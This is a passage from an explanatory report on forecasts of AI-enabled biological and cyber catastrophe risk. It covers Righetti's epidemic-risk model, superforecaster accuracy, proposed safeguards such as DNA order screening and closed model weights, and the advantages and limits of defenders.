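The experts' forecast for safeguards is more encouraging. They estimate that three measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk: better protection against users who try to get past a model's refusals, a requirement that leading models be closed, and a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Governments have not adopted this package, and developers still publish the weights of very capable models, so nobody can count on that reduction today.

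The institute later asked forecasters to predict the results of the 2025 laboratory trial. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most overestimated how much AI would help, and superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than specialists in biosecurity and virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. A small change seems right, because AI helped less than most had expected, but the trial used models that were already old when the results appeared.

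Righetti's report addresses a narrower question and shows the calculations. It covers attacks by one to five people, acting without direction from a state or organisation, that cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti extends the three-part formula by splitting success into laboratory and practical stages and adding the chance that an outbreak spreads and the number of people it would kill. In the main scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a known virus in a laboratory and also helps them plan an attack.

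| | Without this AI | With it, before new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make a known virus and overcome the practical obstacles | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of such an epidemic in a year | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Average deaths a year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The average combines a large chance of no deaths with a small chance of millions of deaths. The number of capable people rises 11-fold but the risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try than biologists with doctorates.

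The scenario also assumes that people without doctorates become twice as likely to try once they know that AI can help. Under Righetti's central figures, the risk with AI would be about 40% lower without this doubling. A large part of the predicted increase therefore depends on a guess about motivation that uplift trials cannot test.

Those figures also suggest that AI would change who is dangerous. Biologists with doctorates account for most of the risk at first, but science graduates account for roughly 60% of it in the scenario with AI. Adding an AI that helps discover new viruses raises the yearly risk only a little further, to 1.3%, but raises average deaths to about 52,000 because the epidemics would be worse.

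Righetti's estimate is very uncertain. The 90% range for the yearly risk with AI runs from 0.15% to almost 13%, and its lower end equals the central estimate without AI. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave similar but somewhat lower figures, with AI raising the risk from 0.1% to 0.6%. Their agreement only modestly supports the estimate, because they were responding to Righetti's report rather than working independently. The calculation is most useful for showing which assumptions matter, and Righetti published an interactive version in which readers can change them.

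Newer forecasts come partly from AI. In September 2026 the institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a dashboard where several leading models forecast biological, cyber and other catastrophic risks every week. Its announcement, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), also cites human experts, who thought an AI-related catastrophe had a 0.3% chance of happening by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. The best models are now nearly as accurate as superforecasters on questions that resolve soon. This is weaker evidence of accuracy about disasters that have never happened, because both models and people have little to learn from.

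### What defenders gain

Defenders also benefit from the way the chances of success at each step multiply. In the five-step example, halving the attacker's chance at any one step halves the chance that the whole attack succeeds. Cutting the chance at every step by a factor of 1.4 cuts the overall chance by a factor of 5.4. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed described existing protection as several imperfect layers, none of which stops everyone.

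Software defenders can use AI to find flaws in their own programs before attackers do. They can see the code and search it before release, and one update can protect everyone who installs it. An AI developer can also give defenders a new model before releasing it to the public. The UK AI Security Institute has found that open-weight models are four to seven months behind in hacking. If that gap holds, defenders would have about that long before anyone could run a similar model without safeguards.

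Defenders have to be very thorough. Suppose that attackers find 30 flaws in a company's systems, and that the company had an independent 80% chance of fixing each one first. The chance that attackers can still use at least one is 99.9%. If the company's chance of fixing each flaw rises to 99%, the attackers' chance falls to 26%. AI may therefore help defenders surprisingly little if it finds only most of the flaws, but it could help a great deal if it finds nearly all of them.

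After a flaw is found, somebody still has to write a fix, test it and get every user to install it, and attackers can study the fix to learn how to attack anyone who hasn't yet. In autumn 2026, the surge in newly discovered flaws came before any matching rise in exploitation, which is consistent with defenders having a lead. But the rise in AI-driven attacks that the NCSC reported in late November suggests that any lead was short or incomplete.

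Defence is slower in biology than in software, where developers can fix a flaw by sending out an update. AI may help researchers design a vaccine or treatment sooner, but they still have to test it on people, and companies then have to manufacture and deliver it. According to a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, health authorities also often identify an outbreak only after it has begun to spread. If cases double every four days, an outbreak grows to 128 times its original size during a four-week delay in detection.

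According to the Belfer Center, the United States has no binding requirement for all private suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Screening is one of the measures that the experts in the 2025 survey expected to greatly reduce the risk, and it works no matter which AI model an attacker uses.

In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) wants governments to build several layers of biological defence now, before AI-enabled weapons are clearly advanced or somebody has used one. These defences take time to build, which is a good reason to start early. Cleaner indoor air and stocks of masks, for example, work against many airborne diseases, even before anyone has identified the disease. But somebody has to pay for them and put them in place building by building, whereas a software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight.
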